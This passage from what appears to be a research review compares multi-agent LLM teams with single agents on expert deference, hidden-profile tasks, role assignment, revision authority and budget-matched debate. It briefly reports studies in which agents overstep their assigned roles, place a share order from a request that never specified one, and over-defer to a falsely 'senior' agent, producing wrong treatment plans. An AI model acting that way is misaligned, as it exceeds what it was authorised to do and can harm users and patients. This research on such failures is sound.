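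Discussion also did better than a vote without discussion on all five benchmarks. On HLE, the score was 28% with discussion and 14% with a vote alone. The strongest model there, GPT-5, scored 29% and the other three scored 15% or less, so the weaker models must often have switched to the better answer.

In their conclusion, Pappu and colleagues attribute the headline range to teams that knew who the expert was, but they calculated it from teams that did not. The same formula gives 3.7% to 24.2% for teams that knew. Those teams also beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, by as much as 8 points on SimpleQA. But the experimenters used the answer key to label the expert. For each question, they named a model that had already answered correctly, if there was one. The prompt that GEPA produced for SimpleQA also stated that the expert's first answer was known to be correct. No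 deployed team has such a label. The result shows that agents can make good use of reliable guidance about whom to trust on a particular question, but that they sometimes reject it. On HLE they reached 36%, whereas following the label every time would have given them about 47%.

The results on the ranking tasks, where one weak model in four had information the others lacked, therefore give good support to the claim that teams hold experts back. The benchmark results mostly show that an unaided team is no better than its best model.

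### When each agent holds part of the evidence

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) studied teams whose members know different things, unlike the usual benchmark team, where all the agents read the same question. Their benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks that psychologists would call hidden profiles. In each task, the facts that all members have favour a wrong option, and the right one becomes clear only when the members combine the facts that each holds alone.

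In one task, four agents play village leaders who must choose where to evacuate. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs. They can reach West City by a bridge, East Town by a tunnel, and North Hill by a driveway or walking trails. All four know that the hotels in West City are ready and that a mudslide has blocked the trails to North Hill. Only the first knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only the second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

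Li and colleagues ran the tasks with 15 models. When the facts were divided among agents, they chose the right option 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1% with the facts divided and 98.1% with all of them. Some models that reason well alone, including versions of GPT-5, improved little after discussion.

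The scores are low partly because of how the tasks were chosen. GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidate tasks, and Li and colleagues kept the 57 on which GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% with only their own share. The other eight tasks came from earlier studies or from Li and colleagues themselves. HiddenBench therefore measures how teams cope when their shared evidence misleads them, but not how often that happens. Li and colleagues also asked agents to keep each message to one or two sentences, which may have discouraged them from sharing details.

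People also find such tasks hard. On three of them, groups of four people were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts (73.3%) but worse when it had to assemble them through discussion (23.3%).

Li and colleagues then tried to find where the teams failed by automatically adding all of each agent's information to its first message on 18 tasks. GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could reason well with the facts once they had them, but they didn't share them on their own.

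Milder measures helped less. In tests of GPT-4.1 on three tasks, telling the agents that their information might differ raised accuracy from 23% to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%. Extending the discussion from 15 rounds to 20 didn't help. Telling one agent in four to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%, so a builder can't assume that a dissenting agent that helps one model will help another. Larger groups also gained less from discussion, which added 35 points in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven. However, groups of different sizes did different tasks, and the largest size was tested on only five.

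### Giving the discussion a structure

A short procedure worked much better than the prompts. In the first stage, which lasts two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the current favourite might be wrong. In the second, each agent summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, then votes. On the 18 tasks, this raised the scores of GPT-4.1 from 3.7% to 80.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17.3% to 72.7% and the smaller Flash-Lite from 4.3% to 74.3%. Every agent has the same instructions, so this is a workflow without roles. The result supports the advice to specify workflows but does not show whether roles would add anything.

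Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, a method published in August 2026, went further and adapted the procedure to the conversation as it develops. After each message, the method works through four steps:

1. Each agent reports how likely it thinks each option is.
2. A program measures the group's uncertainty and disagreement, how repetitive the last message was, how much new evidence it contained, how long the discussion has become, and whether the group has become confident too early.
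3. A controller picks one of four requests: challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, offer a fact that nobody has mentioned, or bring in an agent that has said little.
4. The program sends a request to challenge or explain to the agent that disagrees most with the group, and the other requests to the agent that has spoken least.

The controller doesn't answer the question itself. The simplest version, a set of fixed thresholds, performed best. For instance, if the group is confident but has heard little new evidence, the controller asks for a challenge. This version averaged 83% accuracy on HiddenBench across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents simply took turns. It also beat agents that had all the facts from the start but didn't discuss them, which averaged about 70%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, accuracy rose from 43% to 100%.

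Babu and colleagues also offer a statistical guarantee. Before committing to a request, the program tries out every available one and scores what would happen next. If the controller's choice scores worse than the best by more than a threshold set from earlier runs, the program replaces it. The guarantee is that, in any given round, the controller's choice will stay within the threshold with a probability that the builder sets. It assumes that new discussions resemble the earlier ones, and it doesn't cover all the rounds of a discussion jointly. It also doesn't guarantee a right answer, because the scores are the program's own measure of how the discussion is going. This step appears to add little accuracy. Without it, the threshold controller averages 82% on the same 12 models, and the program doesn't have to try every request in every round.

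It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from adapting to the conversation. Consilience explicitly prompts the agents for facts that nobody has mentioned, while the agents that took turns got no such prompt. The two-stage procedure of Li and colleagues uses a similar prompt without a controller, but Babu and colleagues did not compare Consilience with it. They did test the method on unfamiliar problems. A version that learned from five tasks scored 73% on the other 60, close to the 77% of a version that learned from all of them. On a second set of tasks, which involved planning group trips, the best controller scored 67%, compared with 50% for uncontrolled discussion.

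### Follow-ups from autumn 2026

The later experiments change both the procedure and the models, so they extend the original study rather than replicate it. It is an open question whether the strongest models of late 2026 would still dilute an expert's input over four rounds of free discussion.

In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (September 2026), Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues let teams practise first. One member read transcripts of the team's earlier attempts and proposed changes to who speaks when, what each agent checks and how the team reaches its answer. The team kept up to ten of the strategies that worked. On each new problem, it ran every strategy it had kept, and one member chose among the answers.

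A team of o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 66.7% on five mathematics and physics benchmarks. The best member scored 48.8% alone, and counting every problem that at least one member solved alone gives 59.0%, so the team solved problems that no member had solved alone. In one case o3-mini found the right method but miscounted, DeepSeek corrected the count, and Claude checked the correction. Some of the gain comes from the extra attempts, since the best member reached 58.7% when it played all the parts itself with about the same amount of computation.

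On three benchmarks of knowledge and logic, a second team scored 72.8%, hardly more than the 72.1% of one model playing all the parts. Its score was also below the bound of 79.6%. At least one of its candidate answers was right on 87.9% of the problems, so it often had the right answer and picked another. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues then asked ten other models to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Across all eight benchmarks, the easier it was to tell them apart, the more the team improved on its best member (a rank correlation of 0.90). This matches Laughlin and Ellis's proposal about human groups and demonstrable answers. Even ordinary debate without practice beat the best member on average in both sets of benchmarks, which is another reason not to generalise from the ranking tasks.

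*Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) also tested teams whose evidence was divided among the agents, using medical cases and disaster response. When all the information was reliable, dividing it lowered the accuracy of the agents' answers by 7% to 12% relative to a model that had all of it. The loss was much larger on HiddenBench, where the shared facts are always misleading.

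In Wan and colleagues' main experiment, one agent held false information, and the facts shared by all the agents also contained errors. Averaged over GPT, Gemini and Qwen models, the teams answered 64.7% of the questions correctly but identified the unreliable agent only 14.3% of the time. On medical cases that could be answered from the shared information, teams using GPT-5 answered 86.2% correctly and identified the unreliable agent 10.9% of the time. The teams could often answer correctly because the question didn't depend on the false facts, but those facts stayed in the team's shared record. When models wrote broader treatment plans from records that still contained such errors, 43% of the plans were inconsistent with those based on the correct record. A reviewer who checks only the team's answer would miss these errors, and the next task might depend on them.

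## Experiments that vary roles and authority

Pappu and colleagues did not test their advice to specify roles and workflows, but other researchers have varied who assigns the roles, what an agent's instructions contain, and whether one agent can send another's work back. Their results are clearer evidence for specifying workflows than for assigning roles.

### Who assigns the roles

The largest of these experiments supports letting agents choose their own roles. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) ran more than 20,000 tasks with eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. The tasks were synthetic business problems at four levels of difficulty. A level 1 task might be to review the security of one software interface, and a level 3 task might be to plan a company's move to a new security system in several dependent phases. At level 4, the chief executive, the lawyers and the finance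 chief might want different things, with no single correct answer.

Dochkina compared four main arrangements:

- Coordinator: one agent analyses the task and assigns a role to each of the others, who then work in parallel.
- Fixed order: the agents work one after another. Each reads the finished work of those before it, then chooses its own role or decides to sit out.
- Announced intentions: all the agents state at once which role they mean to take, read one another's statements, and then make their final choice.
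- Full autonomy: all the agents choose at once, knowing only which roles the team took on earlier tasks.

A separate language model graded each result from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for practical use. The quality score is the sum of the four grades divided by 16, so it runs from 0.25 to 1.

| Arrangement | Pilot (8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini, levels 3 and 4) | Larger test (16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6, level 3) |
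|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Fixed order, own choice of role | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Announced intentions | 0.510 | – |
| Full autonomy | 0.503 | – |

In the larger test, the fixed order beat the coordinator by 0.108, or about 1.7 points out of 16. Two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, did about 12% better under the fixed order on tasks of the same level. Dochkina concludes that designers should give agents a mission, a protocol and a capable model, and leave out the roles.

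But agents chose their own roles in three of the four arrangements, and two of those did worse than the coordinator, so freedom to choose can't by itself explain the result. Only in the fixed order could an agent read the others' finished work before starting its own. On the New York trip, the hotel agent would already know when the flight lands, whereas under a coordinator the flight and hotel agents would start at the same time. Testing a team with assigned roles in the fixed order would separate the two explanations, but none of the four arrangements did this.

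The fixed order is also a designed workflow. Dochkina decided who acts when, what each agent receives and when the work stops, and left only the roles to the agents. The best arrangement therefore supports Pappu and colleagues' advice to specify workflows, but casts some doubt on their advice to specify roles. It is slow, since each of the 16 agents must wait for those before it. The full-autonomy teams, which did worst, weren't much like the discussion teams Pappu and colleagues studied. Agents in the full-autonomy teams exchanged no messages about the current task and tended to duplicate one another's roles.

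How much freedom helps may depend on the model. In a free-form comparison with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when the agents chose their roles and 0.574 when roles were fixed. The weaker GLM-5 scored 0.519 when its agents chose and 0.574 with fixed roles. Dochkina infers that models below some level of capability need a rigid structure, partly because they judge their own competence poorly. Claude's agents sat out 8.6% of the time, and GLM-5's only 0.8%. The evidence for a threshold is thin, though, because the differences are 0.3 and 0.9 of a point out of 16 and Dochkina gives no significance test for them. GLM-5 also did better under the fixed order than under a coordinator, so choosing its own role did not obviously hurt it once it could see the others' work.

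No person graded these results, and the tasks were synthetic, so they had no real outcomes to check the grades against. Dochkina acknowledges that language model judges may favour long answers. Some of the scores are hard to explain. In teams with fixed structures, the small GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971 over 300 tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.689. Dochkina suggests that designed structures hold strong reasoning models back, but DeepSeek v3.2 scored highest under the same structures, at 0.978. Comparisons that keep the model and the judge the same are safer to rely on than the scores themselves, although a judge biased towards long answers could still favour an arrangement that produces them.

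Adding agents did not meaningfully improve scores. On level 1 tasks, self-organising teams of 64 agents scored 0.964. Teams of 256 scored 0.967 at 4.6 times the cost, and about 45% of their agents did not take part.

### What a role must contain

If agents can do well without assigned roles, that may be partly because many assigned roles contain very little. Orogat and colleagues tested what an agent's instructions need to include. They had GPT-4o-mini write programs that learn from a dataset to predict things such as Yelp star ratings, then ran the programs and scored the predictions. When the programs predicted categories, they used F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision (the share of predictions of a category that are right) with recall (the share of that category's true cases that the program finds).

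The experiments tested job titles such as "data scientist" and "engineer", alone and with a plan the model wrote for itself. They also tested a procedure based on how experts do such work, and a tool that reports each column's data type, number of distinct values and amount of missing data. The table shows F1 scores on four datasets. The last two rows are for agents without a job title.

| Instructions | WiFi | EU-IT | Yelp | Volkert |
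|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 37.3 | 35.0 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| Job title ("data scientist") | 37.3 | 34.8 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| Expert procedure | 67.0 | 36.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| Data-profile tool | 62.0 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 64.6 |

None of the four job titles changed a score by more than half a point, and the model's own plans didn't help either. The expert procedure raised F1 from about 42 to 96 on Yelp and from about 65 to 95 on Volkert. It made little difference on EU-IT, where the program had to predict job positions, or on a fifth dataset, where the program had to predict a number.

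The tool gave the agent facts about the data but not what to do with them. That was enough on WiFi, where the main obstacle was not knowing the data. Scores stayed about the same on Yelp and Volkert, where the agent lacked a method. They fell on EU-IT, which Orogat and colleagues attribute to the tool drawing the model's attention to columns it couldn't use.

Each setting ran only once, and only with the small GPT-4o-mini. A stronger model may have already learned the procedure and gain less from being given it. The size of the gain on Yelp is also suspicious, because the score reached 100 when a job title was added to the procedure, and perfect predictions are rare in real customer data. The procedure may have led the program to use a column that reveals the answer. The result on Volkert is less suspicious, and the gain there was still almost 30 points. But the test used only one agent,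 so it can't show whether dividing a job among several roles helps.

Titles can also change an agent's behaviour in ways a builder wouldn't predict. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2025) assigned 23 personas to three models, then gave them tasks unrelated to the personas. They measured task success, not factual accuracy. On household chores in a simulated home, GPT-4o-mini did worst as a labourer, DeepSeek-V3 improved as a doctor, and Qwen3-235B did best as a student and got worse as a developer. Scores on database and operating-system tasks were fairly stable, but in a card game DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 71.2 to 45.0 when its persona was a person from Africa.

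Some of these losses may come from the short opening exchange that Cao and colleagues used to introduce each persona, which the baseline lacked. All six racial and regional personas lowered the card-game scores of both GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3, as would happen if the exchange itself were a distraction. A neutral persona would have shown how much of the loss the exchange caused. The exchange wouldn't explain why different personas had such different effects on the same model.

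Procedures can also hurt performance, especially when they require a rigid format. Orogat and colleagues gave ten models mathematics and commonsense questions with no plan, with a free-text plan, and with a plan in the fixed format that CrewAI requires. On school mathematics problems, the small Qwen-7B got 13.0% right with no plan, 28.7% with a free-text plan and 3.4% with the fixed format, which 84.7% of its outputs broke. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 never broke the format, and their accuracy fell by at most 2.9 points. However, the two GPT models took about 2.5 to 4 times as long, and Opus 5 took about 9 to 15 times as long.

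Orogat and colleagues attribute most of the weaker models' losses to formatting errors. These errors can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 made none and still fell from 86% to 60% on a set of 100 harder mathematics problems when its plan had to follow a strict format. With a free-text plan, it scored 84%. On the school problems, each kind of plan lowered its score by more than 13 points. The researchers advise requiring a strict format only where software has to read the output next, and skipping the plan when the model can manage without one. This advice is relevant to teams such as MetaGPT's, whose agents hand structured documents to one another.

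A written role doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay in it. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated a warehouse with a picker that fetched items and a faster packer that shipped them. Agents earned points for each finished operation and lost points for idle time, so the packer lost points whenever it waited for the picker. The instructions named the agents' roles but didn't forbid them from doing each other's jobs, and the software allowed it. The packer took over some of the picking in nine runs out of ten with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but never with GPT-4o-mini. Helping out may be sensible in a warehouse, but on the travel team only one agent should be able to pay. The designer would have to enforce that boundary through the agents' permissions, because a job name may not keep a capable model in its role.

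### A manager that can demand revisions

A role can also include authority over other agents' work. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) tested one common form, a manager's power to send work back. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager. For each of 43 gaming laptops, a flat team and a hierarchical team each wrote a business report using product listings and customer reviews, with the same model in each role.

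In the flat team, four workers acted once each in a fixed order and the manager could only comment, so the team was not self-organising. In the hierarchical team, the manager could reject any worker's output and order a revision, up to twice per report.

Five language models graded the reports from 1 to 5. Average usefulness was 4.72 for the flat teams and 4.62 for the hierarchical ones, and clarity was about 0.09 lower for the hierarchical teams. These drops in quality are small. The result for usefulness held up whichever judge Agachan and colleagues left out, but the result for clarity depends partly on which judges are included. The hierarchical teams also used 51.5% more tokens (74,781 per report against 49,370) and took about a third longer.

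They traced the loss to the revisions. The hierarchical writer's first draft was about as long as the flat team's report and had about as many hedging words, such as "may" and "could". Second drafts had about two more of these per thousand words. The typical revised draft kept 88% of the previous one, and the writer mostly softened claims and added qualifications without rethinking the analysis. In the 11 runs where the manager sent nothing back, the hierarchical reports scored slightly higher than the flat ones, but with so few runs, the difference could be chance.

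With roughly ten reviews per laptop to go on, a cautious claim may be more honest than a bold one. Agachan and colleagues concede that counting hedging words can't separate justified caution from evasion, so the evidence that quality fell comes from the judges. Two people also compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team had written which. One preferred the flat team's report in 14 of 20 pairs, the other in only 7 of 19.

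The experiment also doesn't fully isolate the effect of authority. The flat teams never revised anything, so the comparison is between revision ordered by a manager and no revision. A second draft might have had the same faults if a colleague had suggested it instead. The hierarchical manager also read all the work so far at each step, while the flat team's manager read only the latest output.

Agachan and colleagues also state that authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work, but their experiment did not test this. A script could check only the laptops' specifications, and 85 of the 86 reports got all of them right, which left managers almost no errors of this kind to correct. They base the claim on a pattern in earlier studies, where hierarchies did better on questions with short, checkable answers and flat teams did better on open-ended tasks. The claim also agrees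 with the model of discussion described earlier, in which further rounds are more worthwhile when answers can be checked. As a next step, Agachan and colleagues propose testing the claim directly by comparing revisions triggered by a failed check with revisions that a manager requests on its own judgement.

A central agent can help a group agree even if it has no power to reject work. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, three agents with conflicting cultural norms had to plan a festival. When a fourth agent only summarised their positions, one of three runs reached the threshold for agreement, and did so unsteadily. When the fourth agent also proposed compromises, all three runs passed the threshold within the first few rounds and stayed above it. However, the fourth agent also scored the level of agreement, so it was in effect judging its own proposals. The task was also a matter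 for negotiation, so there was no expert answer that compromise could dilute.

### Vague requests in a fixed structure

Roles may also fit badly with the request a team receives. Huang and colleagues had an allocator divide market research for a new coffee shop among three workers. They wrote the request in three versions: a clear one that implied three tasks, a vaguer one that two workers could have handled, and an open-ended one. The workers saw only the allocator's instructions in half the runs, and also saw the original request in the other half. The researchers ran each of the six combinations three times, and GPT-5 scored the amount of duplicated work from 1 to 10.

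Huang and colleagues conclude that teams do worst under moderate ambiguity. They think agents can follow a clear assignment or adapt to an open one, but a partial specification makes it harder to adapt. The moderately ambiguous version did produce some of the highest duplication scores, including 6, 7 and 8 in the three runs where the workers could read it.

Those scores may have a simpler explanation. The middle version suited two workers, but the team had three, and the allocator gave the third worker tasks that overlapped with the others' instead of leaving it idle. The experiment also varied the clarity of the request while keeping the role instructions the same, so it provides little evidence about partly specified roles. Duplicated work doesn't necessarily make a report bad, either. The clearer result is that workers duplicated more work when they could read the original request, which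 suggests that a workflow should control what each agent receives as well as what it does.

But limiting what agents see can hide a problem in the request. In another test, Huang and colleagues gave ambiguous instructions to GPT-4o alone, and it asked what the user meant. When they put the model into pipelines for booking travel and trading shares, the first agent went ahead without asking in all four scenarios, with three runs each. One travel planner settled on "Springfield", a name many towns share, and a trading pipeline turned an unspecified trade into an order to buy. The agents' instructions didn't mention clarification, which Huang and colleagues think is typical of real systems. A rule about when to stop and ask might have prevented some of these errors, but they didn't test one.

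### When agents defer too much

Huang and colleagues also found a case in which agents gave a supposed expert far too much weight. Five agents in a chain chose a treatment for a patient:

1. The first added risk scores to the record.
2. The second applied clinical guidelines and recommended the correct plan.
3. The third, a senior clinician whose instructions gave it strong biases, recommended a wrong plan that looked safe.
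4. The fourth checked for allergies, contraindications and dosing errors.
5. The fifth wrote the final plan.

In ten runs, the instructions for the last two agents did not mention the clinician's standing, and the final plan was correct every time. In another ten, their instructions described the clinician as highly experienced but also warned that authorities can be wrong, and the final plan was wrong every time.

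Both sets of runs used the same clinical inputs, so the result shows how strong the effect can be in one setting, not how common it is. Still, a small change was enough to defeat a workflow that included a dedicated check. The fourth agent's role was limited to procedural matters, so it was poorly placed to challenge a plan that was safe but wrong. That narrow role wasn't enough on its own to cause the error, since the same agent let the correct plan through when nobody had praised the clinician.

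Here, a description of an agent's experience changed how much other agents relied on it, whereas in the tests by Orogat and colleagues, job titles did not improve an agent's own work. A builder who writes "senior" or "expert" into a role may therefore give an agent more influence without making it more accurate.

These results seem to contradict Pappu and colleagues' finding that teams fail to follow an expert even when the instructions name one. The experiments differ in at least three ways that could explain the discrepancy.

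One possible explanation is the form of the answer. The treatment chain had to choose between two plans, whereas an agent ranking 15 items can compromise by moving items in the expert's ranking a few places towards its own. Pappu and colleagues' results fit this explanation fairly well. Naming the expert hardly helped on the two survival rankings, but it helped on most of the question benchmarks, where compromise is harder.

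The agents' starting positions also differed. In the ranking tasks, every agent entered the discussion with its own answer to defend. The last two agents in the treatment chain had no plan of their own, and their job was to check and write up what they received.

The third difference is who made the final decision. In the ranking tasks, the expert had only one of four votes. In the treatment chain, one agent wrote the plan, and a single remark about the clinician in that agent's instructions could change the outcome. Huang and colleagues found that a better-informed minority often lost to a majority. They had seven agents that searched popular sources and three that checked specialist ones discuss a false news story. Another agent then summarised the evidence and gave a verdict, judging the story true in six of ten runs.

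An agent's influence did not depend reliably on the quality of its evidence in either case. A real expert had too little influence in the ranking tasks, and a false expert had too much in the treatment chain. Telling agents to defer more would help the ranking teams but not the patient. Nobody has yet tested the three explanations against one another. Such a test would need a task in which the named expert is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, with a vote deciding some runs and a single agent deciding the others.

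## Comparisons of a team with a single agent

The experiments described so far mostly compared one kind of team with another. A builder can also give the whole job to one agent. It is hard to compare a team fairly with a single agent, because a team nearly always uses more computation, and a single agent also tends to do better with more computation.

### What an equal budget means

Suppose four agents debate a question for three rounds and beat one agent that answered once. The team made twelve model calls to the single agent's one, so the improvement might come from the debate or only from the extra attempts. To find out whether communicating helped, an experimenter has to give the single agent the same resources as the team.

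Counting calls isn't enough, because an agent in a debate also has to read what the others wrote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore works out how many independent samples cost as many tokens as one debate. If the prompt has c tokens and the answer has ℓ, one sample costs c + ℓ. A debate of K agents over T rounds makes KT such calls, and from the second round on, each agent also reads the K − 1 answers that the others gave in the previous round. The total cost is

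KT(c + ℓ) + (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ

Dividing by the cost of one sample gives the number of samples that the single agent should get:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r = ℓ / (c + ℓ)

Here r is the share of a single sample's tokens that the model writes. With four agents, three rounds and r = 0.8, k is 12 + 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.8, or about 31, so a fair comparison for this debate is a vote over 31 samples. If the prompt is long and the answers are short, so that r is 0.2, k falls to about 17. If each agent rereads all the messages from every earlier round, as in Pappu and colleagues' discussions, k rises to about 50 at r = 0.8.

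Tokens are only one of the resources that matter. Agents working in parallel may finish sooner than one agent doing the same work in sequence, and a team with better tools may do better because of those tools. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also points out that the budgets don't need to match exactly. A comparison can show that a team gains from communicating only if the single agent's budget is at least as large as the team's. To show that the team doesn't gain, it is enough to find a single-agent method that does as well with the same budget or a smaller one.

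### Debate against a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated two possible sources of improvement, voting and debate. Five copies of a model answered each question, then read one another's answers and revised their own. The researchers compared the team's final vote with a vote over the first answers. The earlier vote always takes less computation, because the debate has to produce those same first answers before it can continue.

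The experiments used two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on seven benchmarks that included arithmetic, medicine and common sense. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. Two rounds of debate raised this to 71.5%, but the vote without debate reached 74.7%. Comparing debate only with a single answer would therefore credit it with a gain of 4.5 points, although voting alone gained 7.7. Longer debates did worse, with accuracy falling to 69.1% after five rounds.

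Debate beat the vote in six of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. With Qwen, debate's lower average comes entirely from the arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. The two methods were about equal on the other six benchmarks with that model.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent keeps a weight for every possible answer. The agent picks each answer with a probability proportional to its weight, then adds one to an answer's weight each time it sees that answer. Suppose every agent starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so that it is right 60% of the time. On average, five such agents give three right answers and two wrong ones. Adding these makes the weights 6 and 4, so each agent is still right 60% of the time. In any one debate the answers may split differently and move the agents towards the right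 or wrong answer, but the expected belief never changes, which makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale.

In the model, agents count answers and ignore the arguments for them. Choi and colleagues improved debate with procedures that gave correct answers more influence than wrong ones.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a similar comparison with a larger vote. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 questions from MMLU-Pro for three rounds and scored 56.7%, using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote over 16 independent samples scored 58.1% with about 14,000 tokens per question. The difference could be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval includes an advantage for debate of at most 3.5 points. All five debaters agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

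The experiment also included a placebo, in which each message came from a debate about a different question. Accuracy fell only from 56.7% to 55.0%, so the content of the agents' messages seems to have contributed little.

The result was different when the agents had different evidence. Each of five agents saw four criteria that favoured a wrong option and two of the six that favoured the right one. Debate found the right option 18.2% of the time, while a vote over 30 samples, at nearly the same cost, found it only 1.0% of the time. Both did worse than guessing among the four options, which would have been right 25% of the time, and worse than the placebo debate, which scored 24.8%. The agents rarely shared what they had, as in the hidden-profile experiments by Li and colleagues. All the private criteria came up in only 6% of the debates. One agent that saw all the evidence scored 92.5% at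 about a thirtieth of the cost. Beating a vote is therefore a low standard when the evidence is divided, and a single agent is a more relevant comparison if nothing prevents it from reading everything.

### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also collected results for 516 team configurations from nine published studies, including those of Choi and colleagues, Tran and Kiela, and Kim and colleagues. The teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than votes over several samples or single agents with a matched budget, and did not beat them in 74% of comparisons. Five of the studies also compared teams with a single answer. The teams beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they did not beat a vote.

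The average does not describe agent teams in general, because six of the nine papers were sceptical audits and one paper supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Without that paper, the average shortfall is 2.9 points. Most of the comparisons are also with votes whose budgets nobody verified as equal, and in those the teams were 5.1 points behind. They were only 1.2 points behind in the 114 comparisons that matched a resource, all from two studies. The audit is good evidence that teams have no consistent advantage, but weaker evidence that they are worse.

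The result of a comparison can depend a lot on who runs it. One team method scored 8.9 points above the baselines its developers chose, but fell 2.4 points behind in a later audit by other researchers.

### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela also tested how far their argument about an ideal single agent holds for real models. They limited thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model writes while reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. The questions came from two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and required linking several facts, such as identifying a film's director and then finding the town where that director was born.

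The study compared single agents with five kinds of team, each of which divided the same budget among its members. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, one agent worked on each step in turn, and another combined the results. In the debate team, two agents answered and criticised each other before a third gave the final answer. In another team, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic worked in parallel. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over four models and both benchmarks.

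| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Parallel roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 36.5 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 38.1 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 39.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.3 |

Single agents had their clearest lead at 1,000 tokens. At 10,000, the debate and the parallel roles were within a point of them, but the sequential team was still behind. The teams won easily at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because neither kind of system can reason usefully within such a small budget. Much of the teams' lead at 100 tokens also comes from the Gemini models, whose interface controls the budget only approximately, so a team that makes several calls can produce more reasoning than a single agent with the same nominal budget.

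The agents didn't have to use their whole token budget. With 1,000 tokens allowed on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash typically used 200 to 300 as a single agent and about 500 as a sequential team, so the single agent was more accurate with about half as much thinking. Debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, was a notable exception to the general pattern. On MuSiQue, the harder benchmark, it beat the ordinary single agent by 3 to 5 points at every budget from 500 tokens up. Prompting the single agent to compare interpretations of the question before answering reduced this gap at most budgets, which suggests that the single agent had been thinking too little.

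Teams and single agents also made different mistakes. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 124 right only as a single agent, 72 only as a sequential team and 265 both ways. When only the team was right, it had usually considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. When only the single agent was right, it had kept closer to the wording of the question than the team had. In 23 of those 124 cases, the team had written down the right answer while reasoning but gave a different one at the end.

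Teams caught up with the single agent when Tran and Kiela corrupted the text the agents had to read. They gave Qwen3-30B 1,000 thinking tokens and replaced part of the text with random words. The single agent was ahead when they replaced 30% of the text, and the sequential team was clearly ahead at 70%. Masking words had a similar effect. Deleting words or adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead without giving the team a clear advantage. This fits their prediction for agents that read badly, but few builders would knowingly give an agent such heavily corrupted text.

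*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a checker, after an automatic search had improved the prompts of both. With equal numbers of model calls, the search raised the single agent's score by 9.7 points and the team's by 11.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). When the team could use two to three times as much computation, both scored 73.9%. In this experiment, specified roles gave the team no measurable advantage over one agent, though they may improve one team relative to another.

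### Tasks that require actions

The debate experiments used only questions with short answers, whereas Kim and colleagues studied longer tasks in which agents use tools and react to the results. The latest version of their study covers 260 configurations across five architectures, six benchmarks, and up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The architectures are a single agent, independent agents, a central orchestrator, open discussion, and a hybrid in which an orchestrator's workers can also message one another. The table shows the single agent's success rate and the relative change for two kinds of team.

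| Task | Single agent | Central orchestrator | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office work (Workbench) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
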